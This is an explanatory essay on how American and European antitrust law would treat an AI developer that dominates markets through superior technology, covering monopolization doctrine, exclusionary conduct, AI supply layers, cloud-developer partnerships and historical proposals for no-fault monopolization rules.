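# Antitrust tools against a firm that outcompetes everyone through AI

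## What antitrust law forbids and what it allows

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, governs how firms may compete, combine and use power over a market. It covers agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing cartels, as well as mergers and the conduct of single firms that already dominate a market. The central statute in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890. In the European Union, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union governs dominant firms.

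Antitrust rules on single firms mostly punish bad conduct, not success. A firm may break the law by buying up its rivals or tying customers into exclusive contracts, but generally not by winning the same customers with a better product. An AI developer whose systems did some kinds of work far more cheaply than anyone else's might therefore come to dominate whole markets without doing anything that courts now condemn. Some people would leave such a firm alone unless it also excluded rivals by other means. Others would let the state act on dominance itself, make the firm supply its rivals, bar it from neighbouring lines of business, regulate it like an electricity company, or make it share its profits or computing power.

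### Monopoly power and how courts find it

Monopoly power is the ability to raise price or shut out competition without losing enough customers to make the move unprofitable. It is a matter of degree. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 report on single-firm conduct, took the case of a dry cleaner that can charge a little extra because some customers will not walk another block to the next one. Nearly every seller has that much power over price, and nobody thinks it calls for a lawsuit. Monopoly power is the same thing in a much larger and longer-lasting amount. (The department withdrew the report in 2009, but the court decisions it collected did not change with the department's policy.)

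Direct proof that a firm has charged a monopoly price is rare, so courts usually infer monopoly power by defining a market, measuring the firm's share of it, and asking whether anything stops rivals from entering or expanding.

An antitrust market consists of the products that customers treat as reasonable substitutes. The usual test is whether a single firm that controlled all of them could profitably impose a small but lasting price increase. If too many customers would switch to other products for the increase to be profitable, the market has been defined too narrowly and should include those products.

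The way a court defines the market can determine whether it finds a monopoly. The classic example is *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), known as *Alcoa*, which the Second Circuit decided because the Supreme Court lacked six qualified justices. Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminium ingot. The trial judge counted recycled scrap as a competing product and left out the ingot that Alcoa used in its own factories, which gave Alcoa a share of about 33 percent. Including that ingot raised the share to 64 percent, and excluding scrap as well raised it to more than 90. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, held that 90 percent was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 was doubtful, and that 33 was certainly not enough. He used the highest figure because the scrap came from metal that Alcoa had made and sold in earlier years, so its past decisions about output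 had already shaped the scrap supply.

In 1956 the government lost a monopoly case against Du Pont because the Supreme Court defined the market broadly. Du Pont made almost 75 percent of the cellophane sold in the United States, but the Court counted all flexible packaging, and cellophane was less than 20 percent of that. Economists have criticised this reasoning ever since as the Cellophane fallacy. A monopolist keeps raising its price until customers start to look elsewhere, so at the monopoly price nearly every product appears to have close substitutes. A court that tests for substitutes at that price will miss the monopoly. The right benchmark is the competitive price, but the U.S. Department of Justice conceded that this price is often very hard to work out.

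Later appeals courts have stayed close to Hand's numbers on market share. The Fifth Circuit has said that courts rarely find monopolization below 70 percent, the Tenth has put the usual minimum between 70 and 80 percent, and the Eleventh treats a share of 50 percent or less as too small as a matter of law. In 2008 the U.S. Department of Justice knew of no court that had found monopoly power in a firm with less than half the market.

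Even a very high market share is only a starting point for judging whether a firm has market power. Suppose a firm sells 90 of the 100 units in a market and cuts back to 80 to raise the price. If its small rivals can quickly make another 10 units at about the same cost, total supply stays at 100 and the price does not move, so the firm has very little power despite its share. Courts therefore look for barriers to entry that keep rivals from responding in time, such as patents, scarce inputs, the cost of building a plant, and customers' reluctance to switch. They also ask whether the power will last. The department noted that where technology changes fast, a market can be a succession of temporary monopolies, and a high share today may be a sign of strong competition over time.

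### The two elements of monopolization

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2023), makes it a crime to "monopolize" any part of interstate or foreign trade. The maximum penalties are a $100 million fine for a corporation and ten years in prison for an individual. In practice the government generally brings civil suits and asks a judge for a remedy, an order meant to restore competition.

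Section 2 of the Sherman Act does not define "monopolize". Courts still use the definition the Supreme Court gave in United States v. Grinnell Corp. (1966), which has two elements. The firm must possess monopoly power in a relevant market, and it must have acquired or maintained that power wilfully, as distinct from growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

Grinnell itself was an easy case on both counts, because the company's market share was high and its conduct had little to do with better alarms. Through three affiliates, it held 87 percent of the national market for burglar and fire alarms wired to a staffed, insurer-approved central station. Two of the affiliates had bought a total of 30 alarm businesses. The companies had divided territories and services by agreements going back to 1906, and the largest of them cut prices where it faced a rival and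 raised them elsewhere.

The protection for firms that win by being better goes back to the Alcoa case. After finding that Alcoa had a monopoly, Judge Hand asked whether it had monopolized, since a monopoly may be "thrust upon" a firm. In his examples, a market may be so small that only a plant big enough to serve all of it can cover its costs, changes in tastes or costs may drive out every seller but one, or a single producer may outlast a group of active competitors through superior skill, foresight and industry. Hand wrote that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins", and the Second Circuit saw a strong argument that Congress had not meant to condemn the result of the competitive forces it wanted to encourage.

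US law has no concept of "no fault" monopolization, as the Congressional Research Service put it in *Monopoly and Monopolization*, so having a monopoly is not an offence without a finding of guilty behaviour. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that charging a monopoly price is not unlawful in itself. The usual reason given is that the hope of monopoly profit is part of what leads firms to take risks on new products, and fewer would try if the law punished those that succeeded.

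Alcoa still lost, so the famous line is misleading when quoted alone. The company produced less than 42 million pounds of ingot in 1912 and about 327 million in 1934, and no other company in the United States produced any during that time. Hand was willing to assume that Alcoa had done nothing morally wrong after 1912. But he found that nothing had compelled it "to keep doubling and redoubling its capacity" before others could enter, and he could think of no more effective way to exclude them. He also rejected the defence that Alcoa had earned only about 10 percent on its capital, because a modest profit does not excuse a firm that has monopolized.

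Building ahead of demand and serving every new customer is hard to distinguish from competing well, so later courts have largely required evidence of exclusionary conduct, meaning acts that keep rivals out other than by serving customers better. The opposite is competition on the merits, which means winning customers through better products, lower costs or lower prices. Under this requirement, the kind of growth Hand described in Alcoa would not normally break the law by itself.

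### Europe: abuse of a dominant position

European law uses the term "dominance" where American law uses "monopoly power." The EU's courts describe a dominant firm as one that can act, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors and customers. Article 102 forbids abusing a dominant position but not holding one, and American law makes the same basic distinction for monopoly power.

US and EU law differ in some details, first in how much of a market a firm must hold before the rules apply to it. In September 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition enforcer, adopted its first full *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) to exclusionary conduct. Under them, dominance is generally unlikely below a market share of 40 percent, although the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary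 abuses by dominant companies* (2026) that the Commission has not ruled out finding dominance at lower shares. A firm with 50 or 60 percent of a market could therefore have the duties of a dominant firm under EU law, while an American court dismissed the case against it for lack of monopoly power.

The Commission's press release, *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026), lists predatory pricing, margin squeezes, exclusive agreements and refusal to supply as examples of exclusionary abuse. (In a margin squeeze, a firm that both supplies its rivals and competes with them sets its wholesale and retail prices too close together for them to stay in business.) A firm can defend its conduct by showing that it is objectively necessary, or that it produces efficiencies that outweigh the harm and benefit consumers. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*,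 objects that the Commission still has considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion. That objection matters for a firm that beats its rivals mainly by performing better.

The larger difference is that Article 102, unlike Section 2, also prohibits exploitation, which means treating customers unfairly without excluding competitors. The treaty lists unfair selling prices as an example of abuse. Exploitation cases were uncommon for a long time, but JD Supra's *Antitrust Authorities Target Both Exploitative And Exclusionary Abuses Of Dominance* describes a recent shift towards them in digital markets, most strongly in the EU.

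### Natural monopoly

Hand's example of a market with room for only one plant is what economists call a natural monopoly: a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however one divides the output between two firms,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 homes, laying water mains costs $1 million however many homes connect, and supplying each home costs another $100. One company can serve everyone for $2 million. Two companies with 5,000 homes each would spend $1.5 million apiece, or $3 million together, because each would have to lay its own mains.

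A fixed cost does not always make one company cheaper than two, because running costs per home can rise with volume. Suppose pumping adds a further cost of d × Q², so that each additional home costs more to supply than the last. One company then avoids a second fixed cost F but pays more for pumping, so it is cheaper than two companies by F − 2d × Q1 × Q2. The single company is half a million dollars cheaper if d is one cent, but half a million dollars more expensive if d is three cents.

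AI has the first ingredient, since a developer pays a large sum once to train a model and can then sell its use many times. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) cites earlier work in which Narechania argued that machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly even on a narrow economic definition. Whether a particular AI market satisfies the inequality also depends on how the cost of chips and electricity changes as volume grows, and on how much customers differ in the models they want. Even in a market that is not a natural monopoly, a firm can dominate simply because it knows how to do something its rivals do not.

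### The layers of AI supply

An AI product reaches its user through several layers of suppliers. Narechania and Sitaraman divide them into four and trace a 2024 request to ChatGPT through them. The user types into an application, ChatGPT, which uses a model, GPT-4. The model runs in a cloud, Microsoft's Azure, which rents out computers in large data centres. The cloud runs on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. The chips and data-centre capacity together are called compute.

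The model layer includes training data, the models themselves, and the ways of accessing them. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Others keep the model on their own or rented machines and let outside software send it requests through an application programming interface (API). An application company that builds on an API-only model depends on the model's owner for every task it performs.

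Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes a fully competitive AI supply chain as one with many rivals in each layer and no firm active in more than one. The real industry is some way from that. Google, for example, has its own cloud, models and applications. This complicates market definition, because a court must decide whether the layers are separate markets or one integrated stack. Berin, Suzor and Cerione, in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, expect that decision to influence the outcome of cases. If a firm had a 90 percent share of one application and a small share of cloud computing, whether it looked like a monopolist would depend on how the court defined the market.

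### The leading firm

An invented company, called the leading firm here, helps show what each legal tool would do. Before it arrives, other companies perform a routine business task, such as checking an insurance claim, at a cost of $10, and competition keeps their price at $10 too. The leading firm's AI does the task equally well at a cost of $4, of which $3 is for the model, including a share of its training cost, and $1 is for the application around it. The firm charges $9, sells a billion tasks a year and takes 90 percent of the market, with no exclusive contracts or acquisitions. The case is hypothetical because several developers now share the frontier, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

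No customer is worse off, and those who switch save $1 a task, or about $1 billion a year. The firm earns $5 a task, or $5 billion. So the new technology saves $6 billion a year, and five-sixths of that goes to the firm's owners. The old suppliers keep about 111 million tasks and lose the rest, along with many of the jobs that depended on them.

But customers are much worse off than they would be if a second company had equally good AI. Competition would then push the price down towards $4, and customers would keep most of the $5 billion. Much of the disagreement about such a firm comes from whether people compare the present with the world before its AI existed or with one in which two companies have it. However, if ten companies each risked billions building such a system and nine failed, part of the winner's $5 billion profit is the return that made the risk worth taking.

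An American court would find that the firm has monopoly power, the first element of Section 2, if its cost advantage looked likely to last for some years, but it might well not if rivals were a few months from catching up. The firm's share equals the one that Hand called sufficient, and its rivals cannot currently match its costs. Its lawyers would argue that it cannot charge more than $10 without sending customers back to the old suppliers. Alcoa had a similar ceiling, because imports would probably have surged had it raised its price much further. The Second Circuit still found a monopoly, because Alcoa could set its price anywhere below that ceiling. The leading firm has the same freedom between $4 and $10.

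The firm has a monopoly but has not committed monopolization, because the second element, exclusionary conduct, is missing. It did not buy competitors or lock in customers. Its price is more than double its cost, so it is not engaged in predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive rivals out. The old suppliers lost their business because buyers preferred to pay $9. A plaintiff could cite the other part of the Alcoa decision and argue that the firm kept adding capacity before anyone else could enter, but that argument would probably fail because courts now require exclusionary conduct.

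In Europe the firm would plainly be dominant, but on these facts it has not used improper means to exclude anyone. Its legal risk there is that its price could be found unlawfully high. EU courts ask whether the gap between price and cost is excessive and, if so, whether the price is unfair either in itself or compared with competing products. They might well find nine dollars excessive for something that costs four, but the firm can answer the charge of unfairness by pointing out that everyone else charges ten.

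## The case for leaving a better firm alone unless it excludes rivals

The leading firm breaks no American antitrust law by charging $9 for a task that costs it $4, and many lawyers and economists think the law is right to allow this. They would stop the firm from locking up customers or buying its rivals, but leave its price, profit and 90 percent market share alone. They argue that the hope of profit encourages research, and that courts often mistake a good product for bad conduct.

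### Profit as the reward for risky research

Suppose ten companies each consider spending $2 billion to develop the AI that the leading firm ended up with, and only one will succeed. The winner will earn a profit of $5 billion a year. Ignoring interest, it would take four years of that profit to match the $20 billion the ten spend in total, and the investment makes sense for each company only if the winner can expect to earn at least that much. If they all expect the government to cap the winner's price at $5, the profit falls to $1 billion a year, and matching the $20 billion takes twenty years. Most of the ten would probably invest elsewhere, and customers might still be paying the old suppliers $10.

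Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gave this idea a mathematical form in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992). In their model, one firm owns the best technology and earns a monopoly profit of π a year until somebody invents a better one and takes the market. If the interest rate is r and new inventions displace old ones at a yearly rate of δ, the latest invention is worth

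V = π / (r + δ).

With a profit of $5 billion, an interest rate of 10 percent and no risk of displacement, V is $50 billion. If that risk, δ, is 30 percent, V falls to $12.5 billion, and not all ten companies would still take the bet. Firms in the model hire researchers until the cost of one more equals the value of the extra chance of winning V. A bigger monopoly profit therefore means more research and faster growth.

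In the model, the firm that already has the monopoly does no research, because a new invention would partly replace a profit it already earns, while an outsider would gain the whole profit. Inventors may do too little research, because they ignore the benefit to later inventors who build on their work, or too much, because they ignore the loss to the firm they displace.

In the 1992 model, tougher competition always reduces research because it lowers the profit from a successful innovation. Studies of British companies in the 1990s suggested the opposite, and Aghion and Howitt later worked with three other economists to explain why. Their paper, *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), models industries with two firms each. When the two are level, fierce competition leaves both with little profit, so each has a strong reason to pull ahead. When one has fallen behind,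 fierce competition discourages it from innovating, because catching up would only bring it into a price war. The theory predicts that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. The five economists found this inverted U in the patents of 311 listed British companies between 1973 and 1994. However, Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship in American data.

The inverted U relationship between competition and innovation is weak support for leaving the leading firm alone. A typical industry in the British data had a profit margin of around 5 percent, but the leading firm keeps $5 of every $9 it charges, or 56 percent. That is too far outside the data to place the firm on the curve. If anything, it belongs on the side where more competition brings more innovation.

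Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, apply this economics to AI. They argue that innovation peaks at a "sweet spot", where firms face enough competition to keep improving but not so much that they cannot profit from it. (They credit this to the original Aghion-Howitt model, but the peak first appeared in the 2005 paper.) They think the AI industry may be close to that spot, with about four companies at the frontier and cheaper followers some months behind. The leaders' high profits pay for the next advance, and the followers soon compete those profits away. They therefore suggest that even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, the best policy might be "nothing, at least for now". They also say that leading experts disagree about where AI research should go next, and that the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

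There is some tension in this argument, because followers who catch up within months also shrink the profit that is supposed to fund frontier development. The advice is also meant for an industry with several leaders, whereas the firm considered here has no equal, and no follower has yet competed its profit away. If one did within a year or two, Goldstein and Salib would have been right to advise waiting, but if none did, the monopoly would not face the competition they rely on to limit it.

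### The cost of mistaken verdicts

The second argument is that courts should worry more about wrongly condemning a useful practice than about wrongly letting a monopolist off. Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, made it in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). He reasoned that a monopolist's high prices attract new competitors, who in time undo the damage of a wrongful acquittal, whereas a wrongful condemnation sets a precedent that binds every other firm and that no market force corrects. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Trinko*, warning that false condemnations discourage the conduct antitrust law is meant to protect.

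Even fairly good judges can wrongly condemn many firms. Suppose 100 dominant firms are sued, of which 90 became dominant by making better products and 10 by excluding rivals. Judges who decide four in five cases of each kind correctly would rule against 8 of the 10 firms that excluded rivals, but also against 18 of the 90 that didn't. More than two-thirds of the losing firms would have done nothing wrong, and their losses could deter other companies from competing as hard.

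But the result depends heavily on the starting numbers, and nobody knows the true proportion of cases that involve real exclusion. If it were 50 in 100, only one losing firm in five would be innocent. Jonathan Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, also disputed Easterbrook's premises, arguing that new entrants often fail to erode market power and that courts can and do revise bad precedents.

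Several writers think the risk of error is especially high in AI. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) told the Justice Department that regulators had already misjudged the sector once. Many had expected the big technology platforms to win in generative AI because they held the most data, but OpenAI's ChatGPT became by far the most successful chatbot. Manne and colleagues warned that if enforcers discourage the platforms from entering AI markets or investing in start-ups, they will remove some of the strongest challengers to whichever company is ahead. They also said that AI products often compete with products that don't use AI, so a court that excluded those products could exaggerate a firm's power. This exclusion would make little difference to the leading firm, which has 90 percent of the market even when the old suppliers are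 counted.

Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, compares the regulators to the police in the film who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. His examples of failed predictions include Nokia and BlackBerry, which looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android arrived. These failures are a good reason not to act on forecasts of dominance, but a weaker reason for inaction once a firm has held 90 percent of a market for years, because enforcers no longer have to predict its dominance.

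### What the firm still may not do

The leading firm would still have to obey the rules on exclusive dealing, tying, predatory pricing and mergers.

In an exclusive dealing contract, a customer or supplier agrees not to deal with a firm's rivals. These contracts are common and usually lawful, even for a monopolist. Slawson explains in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* that they become illegal when they close off so much of the market that competition suffers. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), a newspaper with a local monopoly in Ohio refused advertisements from any business that also advertised on a nearby radio station. Local businesses needed the newspaper, so the station lost potential advertisers, and the Supreme Court ruled against the newspaper.

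The leading firm could do something similar with a discount. Suppose it offers insurers a price of $8.50 if they promise to buy from nobody else for five years, and the contracts cover 70 percent of the market's 1.11 billion tasks. A newcomer with equally good AI that needed to sell 400 million tasks a year to cover its training costs could compete for only about 333 million. Each insurer gains 50 cents a task by signing, and no single insurer's refusal would save the newcomer, but together they lose the chance of a price near $4. American courts have usually looked for coverage of at least roughly 40 or 50 percent of a market before ruling such contracts illegal, so these would be at serious risk.

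Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. Slawson lists four elements: two separate products, a seller with market power over the first, buyers with no real choice but to take the second from the same seller, and an effect on a substantial volume of trade. If the leading firm refused to check claims for any insurer that did not also buy its payroll software, the arrangement would probably meet all four.

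The first element is harder to apply when the products are parts of one AI system. Courts usually ask whether enough customers want the second product on its own. For a new kind of combination, some courts ask whether the seller can join the parts better than the customer could. Slawson expects companies that build AI agents into their operating systems to argue that the agent and the operating system are a single product, and thinks the argument may often succeed.

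Barnett defends most tying and expansion into neighbouring markets with an argument that University of Chicago economists made popular. A monopolist can collect its whole profit at one layer, so it gains nothing by taking over the next. Suppose the leading firm sold only its model, for $8 a task, to independent companies that each spent $1 on an application and charged insurers $9. The model costs the firm $3, so it would still earn $5. If it insists on supplying the application too, it probably does so because it can make a better or cheaper one.

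The argument fails if control of the applications protects the model from future rivals. A newcomer would then have to build both a model and an application before it could sell either. Barnett accepts that protecting a model this way can be unlawful when it keeps out an equally efficient rival, and considers this theory a coherent account of the government's case against Microsoft over its web browser.

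Predatory pricing is especially hard to prove. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), a maker of cheap generic cigarettes complained that a larger company was selling its own generics at a loss to force their price up. The Supreme Court ruled for the larger company and set a two-part test. The plaintiff must show that:

1. the defendant's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs; and
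2. the defendant was likely enough to earn back its losses later through higher prices. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, this means a "dangerous probability".

The Court accepted that some price cuts above cost might harm competition, but thought judges could not pick them out without discouraging honest ones.

A claim against the leading firm would fail at the first step if the firm charged $9, or even $4.01, although the lower price would ruin every old supplier. Below $4 the answer is less clear, because the Court did not say which measure of cost to use. If the firm's $4 cost were made up of $2 for running the model and $2 as a share of the cost of training it, a price of $3 would cover the running cost but not all of the training share. Many lower courts would probably allow that price, because they compare prices with average variable cost, which leaves out spending that does not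 change with output.

If a court did count training costs, the firm would be losing $1 billion a year at a price of $3. It could earn that back in under three months at $9 if the rival it had driven out stayed out. Slawson doubts that such a plan would work in AI now, because the main competitors have too much money to be driven out easily and could return when prices rose. European law is stricter on this point because it does not require proof that the firm could recover its losses.

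The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Enforcers can act before any harm occurs and without showing that either company did anything wrong. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the American agencies measure market concentration with an index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. They presume harm if a merger raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. If the leading firm, with 90 percent of the market, bought a rival with 1 percent, the index would rise by 2 × 90 × 1, or 180 points, and end above 8,000. Buying a developer with a promising model but no sales would not raise the index, so the agencies would have to show that the developer was likely to become a competitor.

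### Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers

A company can also gain influence over a possible rival without buying it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, spent 2024 studying three such arrangements. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI and investments in Anthropic of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. All three investors were building their own AI models.

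The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic, for example, reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its investor's cloud. The FTC staff saw a risk that other developers would struggle to get computing power and engineers, and that the funded developers would find it costly to change cloud providers. They also noted that the investors could use what they learned about a developer's technology and customers in their own competing products. The staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal.

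Barnett sees the same deals as a sensible division of labour. Training a frontier model takes more money than most venture capital funds will risk, and OpenAI might have remained a little-known start-up without Microsoft's cash and computers. He argues that critics must show how OpenAI could have entered the market as quickly without such a deal. Microsoft also did not come to dominate chatbots through OpenAI. In December 2025, its Copilot had 9.4 percent of the American market, while ChatGPT had about 75 percent.

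He also stresses that the partnership is no longer exclusive. In January 2025 a right of first refusal replaced OpenAI's promise to use only Microsoft's cloud, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply its cloud services first. That right ended in October. But OpenAI had relied on Microsoft's cloud alone while becoming the leading developer. The terms also loosened while regulators in several countries were examining them, so they are poor evidence of what the companies would have agreed to without that scrutiny.

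Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted to publish the staff's findings but objected to the section on possible future harms. In Ferguson (2025), *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, he wrote that the FTC should not rush to regulate AI, but should make sure that large technology companies do not control AI developers in order to weaken a competitive threat. He became its chairman three days later.

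Several of the inquiries Barnett lists up to the end of 2025 closed without an order against the companies. Britain's competition authority cleared Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and in March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a merger it could review. That month the Justice Department dropped its request that a court make Google sell its stakes in AI developers, and asked only for advance notice of new investments. The FTC opened a broader investigation of Microsoft's cloud and AI business in late 2024.

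Regulators have also looked at deals in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company, as Microsoft did with the AI developer Inflection in March 2024. Germany's competition authority ruled that such a deal can count as a merger, but dropped the case because the sales involved were below the national threshold. The European Commission also closed its inquiry. If the leading firm could absorb its closest competitor this way, the ban on anticompetitive acquisitions would protect competition much less than it appears to.

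The FTC has since turned to the developers themselves. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026). The next month, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agency had demanded records on safety incidents from both companies. Neither report concerns how the companies compete.

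### How long the reward should last

Critics can accept the argument from incentives and still object that a reward for innovation need not last forever. Under patent law, an inventor's monopoly generally ends 20 years after the application date, and then anyone may copy the invention.

Profits in the distant future also do little to encourage investment today. At an interest rate of 10 percent, $5 billion a year forever is worth $50 billion now, and the first ten years account for about $31 billion of that. The ten companies in the earlier example needed a prize worth $20 billion, so they would still have invested if they had known that the winner's monopoly would end after ten years. They would not have invested if it would end after five, because five years of profits are worth only about $19 billion. A monopoly can therefore be limited in time without deterring investment, provided the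 limit is long enough.

The Aghion-Howitt formula strengthens the reply. If new inventions displace old ones at a rate of 30 percent a year, a ten-year limit takes away less than 2 percent of the prize, because the firm will probably have lost its lead long before then. The limit costs the firm a lot only if no rival appears, which is also when customers most need a rival.

Defenders of the leading firm have two good answers. First, investors know in advance when a patent expires, but they cannot measure the risk that a government may step in whenever a company looks too successful. A fixed period set by law would largely solve that problem. Second, it is hard to decide when that period should start, because a patent covers one invention, while an AI developer stays ahead by training one new model after another. If the period starts when the firm first becomes dominant, the firm has less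 reason to keep improving its models as the deadline approaches. If each new model restarts the period, the firm can put off the deadline for as long as it keeps releasing models.

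## The case for acting on dominance without proof of misconduct

Leaving the leading firm alone until it excludes rivals only works if courts can recognise exclusion when it happens. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, Crane (2024) expects courts to lose much of that ability. He argues that AI, along with robotics, synthetic biology and a few other technologies, will undermine the four assumptions behind antitrust law within years or decades. If he is right, the law will need rules that depend on a firm's position rather than its behaviour, of the kind Britain, Germany and the EU already have.

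### Four assumptions about competition

The first assumption behind antitrust law is that competitive markets are the best source of information about what people want and who can supply it most cheaply. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could know everyone's preferences, whereas prices reflect them without anyone collecting them. Crane thinks AI may reveal more than prices do. Disney, for example, has used infrared cameras in a 400-seat cinema to record the audience's expressions and predict whether a film would succeed. Amazon has patented a way of shipping goods before customers order them. Firms can also use AI to measure the efficiency of workers and suppliers directly. AI can replace prices as a source of information if it is better than they are, even if it is imperfect.

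The second assumption concerns incentives. Courts mostly judge what a firm does, because managers' motives are hard to read and competition pushes even selfish managers to serve customers. Crane argues that AI reverses this, because programmers have to write down the system's objective, such as maximising profit, but nobody can follow the steps by which the system pursues it. In his view, a regulator could therefore check whether the objective serves the public, without relying on competition to improve it. This is the weakest part of his argument, because companies give today's language models instructions in ordinary words, and neither those instructions nor the training objective can be used to reliably predict what a model will do. He concedes in a footnote that knowing the objective does not make the outputs easy to predict.

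Third, antitrust law assumes that monopoly is avoidable and that keeping firms smaller does little economic harm. On this account, the break-ups of Standard Oil and AT&T did little harm because the advantages of size ran out fairly early. With AI, better results attract more users, whose data improve the results again, and Crane sees no clear point where this stops. He also expects one system to become good at many unrelated tasks. An AI that writes insurance might learn to prevent fires, then to build houses, cars and aeroplanes. Holding such a firm back would be like "telling an elephant to stop growing", and voters would not give up cheap goods and new medicines to restrain it.

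The last assumption is that enforcers can detect anticompetitive conduct and use the law to stop it. Price-fixing law requires an agreement between competitors, but pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without one. Exclusion is also hard to prove when an algorithm sets the prices.

### The ice cream machine

Crane imagines an automated ice cream machine beside a beach. Its owner tells the AI to maximise profit but never to charge less than marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more ice cream. The AI learns to cut the price almost to marginal cost whenever another vendor appears. The other vendors learn this too and stop coming.

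An invented example shows why the strategy is profitable. Suppose an ice cream costs $1 to supply and the machine sells 200 a day at $3, earning $400 a day before the cost of the machine itself. When a vendor arrives, the machine cuts its price to $1.01. A vendor who matches that price can earn at most $2 a day and quits after, say, three days. The machine has given up about $1,200 in profit and goes back to earning $400 a day. If it had split the sales equally with the vendor at $1.50, it would have earned only $50 a day from then on.

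A predatory pricing claim would fail at the first step of the Brooke Group test, because the price never falls below cost. A court would also struggle to find intent to exclude, because the AI may have learned only that cutting the price is profitable when sales suddenly drop, without detecting that a rival has entered the market.

However, a human vendor with the same strategy would probably win in court too. American law protects the AI vendor because it allows almost any price above cost, and the difficulty of knowing how the AI works adds little to that protection. Long before modern AI, three FTC officials pointed out in *Elimination of the Conduct Requirement in Government Monopolization Cases* (Dougherty, Kirkwood and Hurwitz, 1980) that a monopolist can cut its price far enough to stop an equally efficient newcomer from growing and still make a profit.

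Aaron Edlin proposed a different rule of conduct in 2002 that might deal with the machine. If a newcomer undercuts a monopolist by 20 percent, the law would freeze the monopolist's price for 12 to 18 months. A vendor charging $2.40 would then have at least a year to become established, and no court would have to examine the algorithm. Customers would go without the machine's price cuts during the freeze. Crane cites the proposal but says that no existing antitrust principle requires firms to follow unprofitable strategies, and that adding one would mean reinventing most of the law.

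Only part of his case depends on returns to scale and scope that never run out. The machine requires only a small local monopoly and a low marginal cost, and algorithms can keep prices high even in markets with several sellers. The claims about information and incentives depend on how good AI becomes, whatever the size of the firms that own it. They weaken the reasons for wanting competition, but a court can still protect it.

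The forecast that a few "megafirms" will take over the economy holds only if returns keep rising well beyond the size at which several firms could share a market. Crane admits that returns to scale may flatten, which would leave room for several competing systems, and that returns to scope depend on the generality of AI. AI has become much more general since he wrote, yet several developers still compete at the frontier.

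The case for no-fault rules can therefore be made without the most dramatic part of Crane's forecast. It is enough that a dominant firm can keep rivals out by means that courts permit. Unlimited returns would make breaking up the firm, one no-fault remedy, less attractive because it would waste more. Crane himself expects public regulation of what AI systems are told to maximise.

### American proposals for no-fault monopolization

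A no-fault rule lets the state act against dominance without proving misconduct. Donald Turner, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, proposed one in 1969. His rule would have made it illegal for a firm to hold monopoly power so long that competition seemed unlikely to erode it, unless its position came from economies of scale or unexpired patents. In 1972 the economist Oliver Williamson called lasting dominance a market failure that the government should correct, even when the firm had gained its position lawfully.

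Senator Philip Hart turned these ideas into bills, as First (2018), in *Woodstock Antitrust*, recounts. The Industrial Reorganization Act, which Hart introduced several times between 1972 and 1975, would have banned monopoly power outright. It would have presumed such power, unless the companies could prove otherwise, if:

- a firm's return on its net worth averaged more than 15 percent after tax over five of the previous seven years;
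- two or more firms had not seriously competed on price for three of the previous five years; or
- four or fewer firms had made at least half the sales in a market for three of the previous five years.

A special court of 15 judges would have heard the cases and reorganised the companies. The leading firm would fall under the third test within three years, and today's frontier AI companies probably would too.

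Hart's Monopolization Reform Act of 1976 was narrower. In cases brought by the government, it would have removed the Grinnell defence for firms that had become dominant by being better or luckier. But a firm could still have avoided a break-up by showing that it would lose substantial economies of scale. The bill never got a hearing.

The FTC's Bureau of Competition produced a more detailed plan in 1978, which Dougherty and colleagues defended. The government would have to prove that a firm had held monopoly power for five years, in a market with annual sales of more than $500 million (roughly $2.5 billion in today's money). The court would then normally break up the firm, unless doing so would substantially reduce efficiency. The plan allowed no fines, criminal penalties or private lawsuits for damages.

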